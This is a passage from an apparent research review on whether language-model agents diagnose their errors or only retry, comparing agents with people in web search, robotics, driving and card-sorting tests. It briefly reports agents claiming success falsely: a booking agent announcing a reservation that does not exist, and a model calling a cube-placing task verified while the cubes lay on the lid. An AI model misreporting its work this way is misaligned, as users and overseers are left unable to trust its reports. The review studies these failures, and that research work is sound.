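# Whether language-model agents diagnose their errors or repeat failed strategies, and how to test it against human behaviour

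## What it means to reflect on an error diagnostically

Language-model agents are programs in which a large language model works on a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, editing files or moving a robot arm. An agent reflects diagnostically on an error when it finds the cause and changes its approach to address it. Agents often fail at the first try, and a common remedy is to have them write down what went wrong and start again with that note in view. Agents that do this usually solve more tasks, but the gain may come either from diagnosis or from a second try that would have gone better even without the note.

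*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that has to open a lock. Most agents turn the key clockwise, the key stalls, and the lock stays shut. If an agent then got a second attempt, it could turn the key clockwise again, a little harder. It could try something else at random, such as pushing the key further in or turning it counterclockwise. Or it could infer from the stall that something blocks the clockwise direction, and turn the key counterclockwise for that reason.

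After failing to open a lock with a clockwise turn, an agent may repeat the turn, change something at random, or make a change based on a diagnosis of the failure. A fluent reflection can come before any of these. The agent can write that it used too little force and will grip more firmly, and this sounds as sensible as writing that the lock is blocked in that direction. Any of the three can also succeed. Xie and colleagues distinguish slips, which are small errors of execution such as a missed grasp, from traps, where the approach cannot work under the conditions of the task. If the failure was a slip, the same clockwise turn may well open the lock. Repeating it will not work after a trap, but a random change may happen to be the right one. An observer who has only the written reflection and the final result therefore cannot tell which kind of second attempt the agent made.

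A reflection is the text that an agent or a person produces after a failed attempt, saying what went wrong and what to do next. The diagnosis is the part that names the cause, rightly or wrongly. A strategy is the general approach behind an attempt. If a key doesn't open a lock, turning it harder is the same strategy, while turning it the other way is a different one. A diagnostic change is a change of strategy that addresses the diagnosed cause of the previous failure. It can fail because the diagnosis may be wrong, and an agent can open the lock without making one.

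### Agents, harnesses and attempts

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function that turns a context (text, images or video) into an output. An agent calls that function one or more times and interacts with the outside world. The harness is the software around those calls, and it determines what input the model receives, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and what happens after a failure. Codex and Claude Code are widely used harnesses.

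A past failure can influence a model's next action only if the model's context contains some record of it, and the harness controls what that context contains. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) explains that, within an attempt, the usual harness adds the failed call and its error message to the transcript and prompts the model to continue. Between attempts, some harnesses keep the whole trajectory (the full record of actions and observations), some keep only a short summary, and some keep nothing. Any finding about reflection therefore applies to the model and harness together, a point that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes about agent testing in general.

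The definition of an attempt also matters. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, an attempt runs from a reset of the environment until the agent succeeds, fails or reaches the interaction limit. Individual model calls do not count as separate attempts, so an agent that mistypes a command and corrects it a moment later is still on its first attempt.

### The Reflexion loop

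*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure that later studies have copied and adapted. It changes only the text in the model's context, leaving the weights fixed.

1. The actor, a language model with instructions for the task, makes an attempt and leaves a trajectory.
2. The evaluator scores that trajectory. The score may come from a comparison with the right answer, a hand-written rule, a set of software tests or another call to a language model. Often it is no more than "success" or "failure".
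3. The reflection writer, also a language model, receives the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections. It writes what went wrong and what the actor should do instead.
4. The harness adds this text to a memory, which usually holds between one and three reflections.
5. The actor starts the next attempt with the stored text in its context. The loop runs until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the budget runs out.

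For ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, one version of the evaluator was a simple rule. It triggered a reflection if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions.

Shinn and colleagues reported sizeable gains from the loop and printed some of the attempts in full. In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It finds both on desk 1 and picks up the mug, but then goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, and tries to switch one on. In its reflection, it concludes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and adds that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, it goes to desk 1, takes the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds.

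Shinn and colleagues present this as a corrected plan, but the order of the search was not the problem, and the agent took the mug first again on its second attempt. As far as anyone can tell from the record, the agent benefited from remembering where the lamp stood, not from its doubtful diagnosis.

In a second, stranger case, the agent is asked for the role in the television comedy *'Allo 'Allo!* for which an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* is best known. On the first attempt, it looks up Gorden Kaye, who is not in the film's cast list, and gives his role. The reflection printed with the case recommends searching for Gorden Kaye, which had just failed. On the successful attempt, the agent ignores this advice, looks up Sam Kelly, who is in the cast, and answers correctly, but a table of results would still count the task as solved with reflection.

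Newer prompts require more specific reflections. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) tested a Reflexion-style agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two-dimensional physics puzzles. Under its prompt, the reflection writer must state which strategy the agent pursued and propose one concrete different action, including object names, approximate coordinates and the expected mechanism. This detail makes it easier to check the plan against what the agent does next, but it doesn't ensure that the plan addresses the cause of the failure.

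### Four links from failure to repair

To repair an error diagnostically, an agent must notice that it failed, identify the true cause, choose a change that fits that cause, and carry out the change. Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed, and each kind of failure leaves different traces.

When an agent does not notice the failure, it stops and reports success. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that announces a reservation when none exists in the database. Noticing something odd along the way does not always reveal the failure. In one *LEAF* task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to put cubes into a box with a transparent lid. It noticed that the arm kept stopping short but concluded that the cubes had reached the floor of the box. It reported the job as verified while the cubes lay on the lid.

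An automatic evaluator can miss a failure too. In one set of Python problems, Shinn and colleagues let the agent write its own tests, and about 16% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong. Nothing prompted the agent to reflect on these errors. Many experiments tell the agent that it failed, so they don't test whether it would have noticed.

A wrong diagnosis is harder to spot, since the reflection may be detailed and confident. Its sign is a run of small adjustments to an approach that cannot work. Xie and colleagues found that in about half of the attempts where strong models missed a hidden cause, the models attributed the failure to imprecise movement and altered speed, force or distance. An observer must know the true cause independently to recognise the mistake, so tasks with a planted cause are valuable.

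A model can diagnose a problem correctly and still choose a poor remedy. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer problems such as a failing supplier or a congested port from noisy weekly figures. Each week, the model wrote down what it believed was happening and placed an order. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 identified between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week. Yet two of the four did worse overall than a fixed ordering rule that ignores the warning signs. Some responses were too small or too late, and others cost more than the losses they prevented. The models had no second attempt at the same 26 weeks, so the study tests how they act on a diagnosis but not whether they repeat a failed strategy when they retry.

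Lastly, the agent may plan the right change but not make it, so that its next attempt contradicts its written plan. Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026), in *DrivingBench*, put four models in control of a real Toyota Corolla on a 127-metre course marked with cones. Each model had up to three attempts and was asked to reflect after each failure. The reflections were largely accurate. Grok 4.6 planned to send each steering command before the previous one ran out, because the car otherwise came to a halt, but on its next attempt every follow-up command arrived too late. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it would ignore the colour of the cones, which had misled it, and follow the line of cones on its left. It then drove straight and stopped at 6% of the course, as it had twice before.

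After covering 49% of the course on its first attempt, GPT-6 Astra planned to move in shorter steps at 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second near bends and obstacles. On its second attempt it followed this plan, kept to those speeds throughout, checked the cameras 33 times instead of 13, and finished. All four links appear to hold here. But each model had only one series of attempts, and nobody ran Astra a second time without its memory of the first, so luck may have contributed.

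Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model correctly states what it should do but doesn't do it. The gap also appears in much simpler settings. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested an older and smaller model, Gemma2 27B, by having it work out which of several options a standard decision rule favours and then choose one. The paper counts 89% of the model's calculations as correct, but the model did not reliably act on them.

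A model that is better at detecting, locating or correcting its errors is not necessarily better at the other two. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured the three abilities separately in earlier models. A Claude model detected only 10% of its errors and GPT-3.5 detected 82%, yet both corrected their errors more often than a stronger DeepSeek model did. Evidently, a model can get the right answer on a second attempt without having recognised what was wrong with the first.

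### Why a higher score does not show diagnosis

Language models usually vary their output from run to run, so extra attempts raise the number of solved tasks without any learning. If an agent has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose an agent learns nothing from its failures and solves a task with probability *p* = 0.5 on each independent attempt. It would solve 50% of tasks on the first attempt and 87.5% within three. Its recovery rate, the share of initially failed tasks that it solves on a later attempt, would be 75%. An experimenter who asked the agent to reflect after each failure, and compared only the first and last scores, could credit the whole rise to reflection.

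The basic control is memory-free retry, in which an agent tries again without seeing any of its earlier failures. In *VRL-Bench*, this agent carries no text derived from the failure across the reset, and it gets the same starting state and number of attempts as the agents that keep a memory. Xie and colleagues start a fresh agent in a new session. In a version of this control, Shinn and colleagues' ALFWorld baseline skipped the reflection, reset the game and tried again. The measure of interest is the success rate within *k* attempts with reflection minus the rate within *k* attempts without memory.

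Retrying without reflection is a fair control only if the model's output can vary. Gumaan points out that a model which always picks its most probable output will repeat the same action when given the same context. Retrying then cannot help, and reflection looks better merely because it changes the context.

An agent can beat the control without diagnosing its error, because what helped it could be a fact in the record of the failure, such as the position of the lamp. It can also diagnose the error correctly and still only tie with the control, because it fails to carry out the repair, as Grok did in the car. To tell whether an agent diagnosed its error, researchers have to compare the stated cause with the true one, and the stated plan with the next attempt.

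### A behavioural standard

Judging whether a model reflects diagnostically does not require a view about what goes on inside it. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, call their standard "explicitly functional, not mechanistic". They ask that a model which names a fault should avoid that same fault on the next pass, but they do not require human-like processes. An observer can compare the written reflection with what the model does next, even if the reflection does not faithfully report how the model reached its output.

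People can meet or miss the same standard. *TEC* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) had participants in a web-search study record an error diagnosis and a corrective plan after every wrong answer, and also prompted language models to reflect between attempts. The standard concerns only what people and models state and then do, so we can use it to compare them without assuming that they think alike.

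Different kinds of study can answer different parts of the question:

- Studies that give people and agents the same questions and the same reflection step can show who changes strategy after an error, and who recovers.
- Unfamiliar games and psychological tests can show how people and models revise a belief when the evidence turns against it.
- Comparisons with memory-free retry can show how much of a gain would have come from trying again.
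- Counts of same-error repetition, where a later attempt fails in the same way as the earlier one, can show whether the fault goes away once the agent has named it.
- Tasks with a hidden cause, which blind repetition cannot solve, can show whether the agent works that cause out.
- Experiments that alter the failure record or the stored lesson can show whether the content of the text affects the next attempt, or whether any text would do.

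## People and agents answering the same questions with the same reflection step

Researchers can compare people with agents directly by giving them the same questions, telling them when an answer is wrong, and asking them to write a reflection before trying again. Zhang and Liu, with Zhan and Ai, did this for web search in the Trial-and-Error Collection (TEC). People recovered from a wrong first answer more often than any of the agents, and Zhang and Liu conclude that people diagnose their errors while the agents mostly rephrase their searches. The gap in recovery is clear in their data, but their conclusion about diagnosis is much less secure because people and agents may have been recovering from quite different failures.

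### How the study worked

The 46 participants, mostly university students, answered factual questions by searching the web. They earned $10 an hour, practised on four tutorial questions, and then worked through a set of 58 in random order. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited and their clicks, scrolling and mouse movements.

For each question, a participant went through these steps:

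1. Before searching, they rated how familiar and how difficult the question seemed, and noted a first search plan.
2. They browsed freely and marked at least one passage as evidence for their answer.
3. They submitted the answer and rated their confidence in it.
4. GPT-4o compared the answer with a list of accepted answers, and the platform told the participant whether it was right.
5. After a wrong answer, they watched a replay of their own browsing and filled in a form with a diagnosis of the error and a corrective plan, in order of priority. Then they went back to browsing.

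Participants could give up after five failed attempts. The data contain 5,370 attempts in 2,424 series, each consisting of one person's attempts at one question. Participants reached the right answer in 2,156 series and gave up in the other 268. They completed 2,946 reflection forms, one for each failed attempt that they followed with another. When they gave up, they filled in a different form about their reasons.

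The agents came in four designs:

- The plain model answered from what it had learned in training, without searching.
- The retrieval system wrote a search query, received the full text of the results and composed an answer from them.
- The search agent alternated between reasoning and acting, and chose which search results to open.
- The browser agent operated a Chrome browser, much as a person would.

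Zhang and Liu built each design on two models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B, and allowed up to five attempts per question. After each failure, they gave the model the full context of its previous attempt and prompted it to reflect. The retrieval system and the search agent had the text of the pages and a history of their actions. The browser agent also had the structure of each page and every change to it, which is roughly what people saw in the replay.

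### First attempts and recoveries

The best agent did about as well as people on the first attempt and then fell behind. In the table below, the recovery rate covers the four attempts after the first. The last two columns are inferred and give the whole numbers that best fit the published percentages.

| Who answered | Model | Solved at first attempt | Solved within five | Recovery rate | Questions (inferred) | Recoveries (inferred) |
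|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 56.6% | 88.9% | 74.5% | 58 | about 784 of 1,052 |
| Search agent | GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 79.3% | 50.0% | 58 | 12 of 24 |
| Search agent | Qwen3-8B | 50.0% | 64.8% | 29.6% | 54 | 8 of 27 |
| Retrieval system | GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 72.4% | 44.8% | 58 | 13 of 29 |
| Retrieval system | Qwen3-8B | 48.1% | 68.5% | 39.3% | 54 | 11 of 28 |
| Browser agent | GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 59.6% | 37.1% | 57 | 13 of 35 or 36 |
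| Browser agent | Qwen3-8B | 18.6% | 32.6% | 17.1% | 43 | 6 of 35 |
| Plain model | GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | 55.2% | 31.6% | 58 | 12 of 38 |
| Plain model | Qwen3-8B | 21.4% | 32.1% | 13.6% | 56 | 6 of 44 |

The browser agent did poorly even though it had the richest tools. Zhang and Liu explain that it went straight to web addresses from the model's memory when it should have used a search engine.

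The best agent's recovery rate of 50% appears to be 12 of 24 questions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 69%. The human rate of 74.5% is outside that range, so chance in the agent's run is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The true gap could still be much smaller or larger than 24 points.

The scores in five of the eight agent rows can't be percentages of 58 questions, although Zhang and Liu describe running every design on all 58. Crashed or unfinished runs may be the reason. The mismatch matters most for the browser agent on Qwen3-8B, which seems to have results for only 43 questions. If the other 15 counted as failures, its score within five attempts would drop from 32.6% to 24%.

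The 88.9% in the human row is also the share of series that people solved with no cut-off (2,156 of 2,424), even though Zhang and Liu cut each person's series off at five attempts for the comparison. Judging by the averages they report, the cut-off removed between 170 and 195 attempts. Either almost none of these attempts succeeded, or the 88.9% includes some successes after the fifth attempt. In the second case, people's recovery rate within five attempts would be somewhat lower than 74.5%.

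### How far recovery depends on the questions

If each retry were independent and as likely to succeed as the first attempt, people would recover 96.5% of their failed questions within four more attempts, and the best agent would recover 97.1%. Both recovered a far smaller share.

People succeeded on 56.6% of first attempts but only about 27% of later ones (784 of 2,946). The rate fell because people retried only the questions they had already answered incorrectly, which tended to be the harder ones, so reflection need not have done any harm.

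Zhang and Liu note that the number of attempts people needed to succeed follows a geometric distribution, which suggests a roughly constant chance of success at each attempt. Retrying without learning would also produce a constant chance, so the fit is not evidence that people learned from their errors. The chance also cannot be constant across the whole dataset, given the fall from 57% to 27%.

Someone who learned nothing, but had a 29% chance of answering each leftover question correctly on each new attempt, would recover about 75% of those questions within four attempts. With a 16% chance, they would recover about 50%. The published gap could therefore exist because people learned more, or because their leftover questions were easier for them than the agent's were for the agent.

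A made-up example shows how strong this second effect can be. Suppose each failed question is either fairly easy, with a 40% chance of success on every later attempt, or hard, with a 10% chance. A person or agent that retries four times will recover 87% of the easy questions and 34% of the hard ones. If easy questions made up 75% of people's failures and 30% of the agent's, people would recover 74% overall and the agent 50%. These are almost exactly the published rates, even though people and agents in this example are equally good at recovering from any given question.

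People's failures in TEC may plausibly differ in kind from a model's, but nobody knows whether they do. People make careless mistakes on questions they can answer, such as giving an answer in the wrong format, and they can fix these quickly. A model's failures may be concentrated on questions it would get wrong every time. Comparing recovery only on the questions the agent missed would remove part of the problem, and the public TEC records include what people did on each of them.

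The best agent averaged 2.17 attempts per question, or about 126 in total. If it used all five attempts on each of the 12 questions it never solved, its 12 recoveries took about 20 further attempts, or 1.7 each. The same calculation for people gives about 2.2. With only 12 recoveries by the agent, these figures weakly suggest that it mostly recovered soon or not at all, while people kept finding answers for somewhat longer.

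### Whether people's plans followed from their diagnoses

Zhang and Liu base their claim that people reflect diagnostically mainly on a table that shows, for each diagnosis, the share of forms that listed each corrective plan. When people diagnosed a format error, they planned to correct the format in 57% of cases. When they blamed an unreliable source, they chose "deeper processing" in 44%. Plans for ineffective search varied more, with 34% deeper processing and 32% a better search. Zhang and Liu interpret this pattern as "genuine diagnostic reasoning rather than blind repetition".

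Whether these percentages are high depends on how often people chose each plan overall. If they chose deeper processing on 40% of all forms, then 44% after an unreliable source would be only slightly more than usual, and 34% after an ineffective search would be less than usual. If the overall share were 15%, both figures would suggest a strong link. A link between diagnosis and plan requires the mix of plans to change from one diagnosis to the next. The uneven distribution of plans within each diagnosis, which Zhang and Liu stress, does not show this, because it would also occur if people had a favourite plan and chose it regardless of what had gone wrong.

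The figure for format errors probably passes this test, since few people would plan to correct the format after any other kind of mistake. Format errors are also the least interesting case, because the diagnosis makes the remedy almost obvious, and a person who retypes a date in another format has kept the same strategy. Poor searching is closer to the errors that matter for agents, and people chose the obvious remedy for it less than a third of the time. That isn't necessarily a bad sign, because reading the results more carefully can be a sensible response to a search that seems to have failed.

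A more serious problem is that the participant filled in both entries on one form at one sitting, and people like their answers to be consistent. Someone who has already decided to read more carefully can choose a diagnosis that fits this plan, and a wrong diagnosis can still lead to a matching plan. The table therefore doesn't show whether the diagnosis was right or whether the person carried out the plan. It also pools forms from only 46 people, about 64 each, so the habits of a few could shape some of the rows.

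TEC contains the data for a better test. The extension recorded the next attempt in full, so a researcher could check whether people who planned a better search changed their queries more than people who planned to fix the format. After they succeeded, participants also reported any shifts in strategy, and a researcher could compare those reports with the browsing record.

Zhang and Liu prompted the agents to reflect after each failure but publish no such table for them, so the human figures alone cannot show a difference between people and agents. A table for the agents might well look just as orderly, because models can write sensible plans and then fail to carry them out, as two did in *DrivingBench*.

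### Query similarity as a measure of strategy change

For the agents, Zhang and Liu measured how similar the search queries were from one attempt to the next. They compared every query in one attempt with every query in the next and averaged the results. They measured similarity of wording by Jaccard overlap, the number of words two queries share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. For similarity of meaning, they used a small embedding model, which converts each text into a vector so that texts with related meanings lie close together. They also measured how close each query was to the original question.

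The queries "who first sang Smoke Gets in Your Eyes" and "original singer of Smoke Gets in Your Eyes" ask for the same thing, yet they share five of eleven distinct words, an overlap of 0.45. A search for "Roberta 1933 Broadway cast" shares no words with either and takes a new route to the answer, through the musical the song comes from.

People's queries moved further in meaning from the question with each attempt. The agents reworded their queries but stayed close to the original meaning. Zhang and Liu infer that people changed strategy after an error and that the agents' reflections produced no substantial change. The comparison covers only the retrieval system and the search agent, both running on GPT-4o-mini, because the other designs sent few queries or none.

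This is better evidence than the forms because it concerns what people and agents did, but it still leaves several explanations open. Only people who keep failing reach a fourth or fifth attempt, so the later points on the human curve come from harder questions and from a smaller, different group of series. Participants made 6,657 searches in 5,370 attempts, about 1.2 per attempt, so an attempt's average can come from a single query. Queries can also drift away from the question simply because the searcher has learned new names. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that, without any reflection step, take new query terms from earlier results and gradually narrow the search.

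Searches on a single question also normally stay close in meaning. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,482 trajectories of the search agent Tongyi DeepResearch. On a scale where 1 means the same direction in the embedding space, adjacent queries averaged 0.657, non-adjacent queries from the same trajectory 0.575, and random pairs from different trajectories 0.237. These values depend on the embedding model, so they can't be used as a benchmark for TEC, but they show that two queries on one topic will be similar even when they are several steps apart. To call an agent "anchored", a researcher therefore needs to know how similar queries are when the strategy has changed.

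A small edit can also be the right fix. "Who first recorded Smoke Gets in Your Eyes" differs by one word from "who first sang Smoke Gets in Your Eyes", but the two can have different answers. Both similarity measures would probably rate the two questions as nearly identical.

#### Newer search agents

Liu and Zhu (2026) examined whether changing direction helps search agents in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*. They ran six newer open-weight agents on 830 difficult questions, using a fixed collection of documents in which human annotators had marked the useful ones. They counted a query as a repeat if its word overlap with the previous query was at least 0.85, and as a change of direction if the overlap was below 0.25.

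Near-identical repeats were rare, making up 0% to 1.5% of moves for five of the agents and 5% for gpt-oss-120b, which was also the least accurate. Jumps made up 44% to 70% of moves. When Liu and Zhu compared agents on the same question, those that repeated themselves more were less likely to find a document containing the answer, while jumping more often made no difference to success.

Two of their cases show why. One question asked for a bird and gave clues to a US state, including that it borders a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 took that clue to mean that the answer lay abroad, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and interpreted the remaining clues to fit. Kimi K2.6 checked candidate states one by one and arrived at Idaho and the mountain bluebird with almost the same number of searches. On a question about a podcast guest, Kimi switched to a new approach 54 times in 90 turns without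 finding the answer, while GLM established one fact at a time and finished in 19 turns.

The evidence a search found made far more difference. On the 366 questions where some agents found a document containing the answer and others did not, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. A measure of strategy change would therefore be more informative if it were based on whether the next attempt finds new and relevant evidence than if it were based on the wording of queries.

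The harness can even make an agent seem to repeat itself. Tongyi DeepResearch at first seemed to do so on 4.8% of moves, but Liu and Zhu found that it was sending queries in a format their harness rejected. When they excluded the rejected calls, the figure fell to 1.5%.

None of this replicates TEC with newer models. Each agent made a single attempt at each question, nobody told it that its answer was wrong, and no people took part. Liu and Zhu also measure jumps only by changes in wording, and TEC's agents changed their wording too. Liu and Zhu's results still count against the idea that search agents generally send the same query over and over.

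### The singer of "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes"

Zhang and Liu illustrate the contrast with the question "Who sang Smoke Gets in Your Eyes first?" The accepted answer is Tamara Drasin, who sang it in the 1933 Broadway musical *Roberta*. A participant first answered "G. Niesen", meaning the singer Gertrude Niesen. On the form, the participant wrote that they had misinterpreted the question and planned to search deeper, and their second attempt succeeded.

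The agents took longer or never found the answer. The plain model guessed one artist after another and failed all five times. The retrieval system found text that mentioned "Tamara", but it switched between her and Niesen, never supplied her surname, and also failed five times. The search agent found the answer by its fourth attempt. The browser agent answered Niesen for three attempts and gave the correct answer, Drasin, on its fifth.

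The person's change counts as diagnostic, but it is debatable whether the first answer was an error. Niesen recorded the song on 13 October 1933, and *Roberta* did not open on Broadway until 18 November. Drasin may have sung it earlier in rehearsal, so the dates don't establish who sang it first, but Niesen is a reasonable answer to the question as worded. The participant had to work out that the question meant the stage performer, and the strongest clue was being told that Niesen was wrong.

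The retrieval system's answer, "Tamara", identified the right woman. The production billed Drasin by that name alone, and the system lost the point for leaving out her surname. This is a milder error than failing to identify the singer, so the browser agent is a better example of an agent holding on to a failed answer.

Disputes of this kind are common in the benchmark behind TEC. The questions come from *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), for which Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues drew 301 at random from NQ-open, a well-known set of factual questions. They examined 493 answers that human judges accepted but a strict text match rejected. In 14% of these cases, the question was ambiguous or the reference answer was wrong. Zhang and Liu removed ambiguous or disputed questions, added dates where the answer changes over time and widened the lists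 of accepted answers, but the song question remained.

The GPT-4o judge agreed with exact text matching on 94.8% of attempts. But Kamalloo and colleagues showed that text matching rejects many correct answers, so this agreement is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy. When the judge rejects a correct answer, it is recorded as a failure, and the person or agent can then "recover" by guessing which wording the judge will accept. The format errors on people's forms suggest that they did this to some extent.

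Zhang and Liu's choice of questions also works against the agents. They write that they kept only questions that WebGPT, an early OpenAI system with web access, had got wrong, because questions that models already answer correctly reveal little about recovery. (WebGPT is not among the 12 systems that Kamalloo and colleagues list, so the origin of those failures is unclear.) This selection favors questions that are hard for language models in particular. If a question's phrasing misleads a model, the model may well misread it again on every retry, while a person may not misread it at all. The best agent nevertheless matched people on first attempts, so the selection did not make the questions uniformly harder for agents.

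### Other differences between the people and the agents

The gap between people and GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-8B is a poor guide to the gap between people and current models. Both are small models, far behind the frontier models of late 2026, and small models can differ sharply from slightly larger ones in how they search. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) ran a search agent called Search-R1 on about 7,400 questions. It made 296 searches in total when built on a model with 3 billion parameters and 18,400 when built on one with 7 billion. TEC's results also vary by model. With the same search-agent design, recovery was 50.0% on GPT-4o-mini and 29.6% on Qwen3-8B.

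People also had more practice. Participants worked on about 53 questions each on average and filled in the reflection form dozens of times, so they could learn what kinds of answer the judge accepted and which search habits worked. The context that Zhang and Liu describe for the agents covers only earlier work on the same question. Agents can benefit from experience too. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents that had recovered from one error were better at recovering from a later error of the same type, but it found little evidence of a benefit for other types. Some of the human advantage in TEC may come from practice on earlier questions rather than from reflection on the current one.

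People had to mark a supporting passage before submitting an answer, which may also have helped them by discouraging guesses. Zhang and Liu mention no such requirement for the agents.

The position of feedback in an agent's context could affect how well the agent recovers from an error. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave tool-using models the same error messages at different places in the conversation. Delivering the error in a new user turn, with the failed exchange still visible, raised success on one benchmark's explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. A second test showed no measurable gain. Those errors were failed tool calls, not wrong answers, but placement alone made enough difference on the first benchmark that a different harness might have narrowed or widened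 TEC's gap.

TEC had no condition without reflection, which matters most for the question of diagnosis. Before every retry, people filled in the form and agents received a reflection prompt. The rise in people's success from 56.6% to 88.9% may be partly due to the diagnosis, but also to watching the replay, learning that the first answer was wrong, or simply spending longer on the question. Having the agents retry the same questions without memory of their first attempt would have shown how many of the 12 recoveries needed a reflection. People can't forget their first attempt, but some could have retried without filling in the form.

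## How people and models revise beliefs in unfamiliar games and psychological tests

In TEC, people recovered from wrong answers more often than the agents did, but both had to reflect before every retry. Other studies give people and models feedback and let them decide how to use it. Most of these tests give feedback after every move within a single attempt, so they measure how soon a player drops a belief that no longer works. Good models match people on the simplest tests. On less familiar tasks, some models adapt well and others keep repeating the same failed action.

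### People repeat themselves too

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed how a successful method can keep people from noticing a better one. He asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars of known size. The same method solved every problem in the first series: fill jar B, use it to fill jar A once and jar C twice, and the required amount remains in jar B. Luchins then added problems with a much shorter solution.

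| Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Amount wanted | Result of the practised formula (B − A − 2C) | Shorter solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C = 20 |
| 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C = 25 |

With jars that hold 23, 49 and 3 units, the formula works but takes more steps than necessary. With jars of 28, 76 and 3, it gives 42 instead of the required 25, which people could get by filling the 28-unit jar and pouring off 3. Many people who had practised the formula kept using it when a shorter method existed, and some could not solve the problem on which it fails. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, cites it as a case of people persisting with a learned solution when a better one is available.

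The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which also dates from the 1940s, measures this kind of repetition. The player sees four reference cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols, and has to match each new card to one of them by a hidden rule, such as colour. The examiner says only whether each match is right, and the player works out the rule from this feedback. After a fixed run of correct matches (ten in the versions closest to the original), the examiner changes the rule without saying so. A perseverative error is a wrong match that follows the old rule after the change.

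Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, gave 30 healthy adults a 64-card version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. On average, the adults completed 4.73 rules and made 6.87 perseverative errors and 2.80 other errors. Players can't know that the rule has changed until a match fails, so even a perfect player makes about one perseverative error per change. These unavoidable errors account for nearly five of the 6.87, so over the whole test people stuck to an old rule for only about two cards more than they had to.

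### Language models on card sorting

Hao and colleagues gave the same test to three models that are now old, running it ten times in each condition. In one condition the model answered straight away, and in another it wrote out its reasoning first. The results below are for cards described in text, whereas the people saw pictures.

| Player | Rules completed | Perseverative errors | Other errors |
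|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.73 | 6.87 | 2.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 5.00 | 6.30 | 2.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with reasoning | 4.80 | 6.80 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 4.60 | 7.60 | 2.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct answer | 0.50 | 15.90 | 22.90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct answer | 0.40 | 10.10 | 29.90 |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 0.30 | 11.60 | 28.70 |

The models did about as well as people when they reasoned in writing, but rarely completed even one rule when they didn't. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern when they disguised the test as a task about classifying alien planets, so the models were probably not just recalling a famous experiment.

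A low count of perseverative errors can mislead when a player does very badly. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was shown pictures and asked for a direct answer, it made only 1.70 perseverative errors, far fewer than people, but 40 errors of other kinds. It almost never learned a rule, so it rarely had one to keep using after the rule changed.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, found the same weakness in six older open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They did not let the models reason in writing, on the grounds that the human test calls for quick responses. The models matched 27% to 44% of cards correctly, and 31% to 50% of their answers followed an old rule. The older human studies that de Langis and colleagues cite put adults at 70% to 80% correct. More practice with a new rule did not help the models, and their accuracy fell as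 the conversation grew longer. Size made little difference, since the largest model scored 40% and a model a tenth of its size scored 44%.

#### Whether the models err in a different way

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared 120 people with GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people, and the other four models did better. People made more non-perseverative than perseverative errors. The four better models made more perseverative errors, though for GPT-4o the two averages were almost equal. Li and colleagues take this as one sign that models learn in a non-human way.

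Making more perseverative errors than other errors may only be a sign that the models played well. After a rule change, a perfect player makes one perseverative error by following the old rule and learns that it no longer applies. The player then has to guess between the two remaining rules and is wrong about half the time. Most of its errors are therefore perseverative, while a player who also makes careless mistakes will have a larger share of other errors. The people Hao and colleagues tested also showed this supposedly non-human pattern, with 6.87 perseverative errors and 2.80 others. To compare how rigid two players are, researchers would need to count only the perseverative errors beyond the unavoidable one at each rule change.

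#### Newer models

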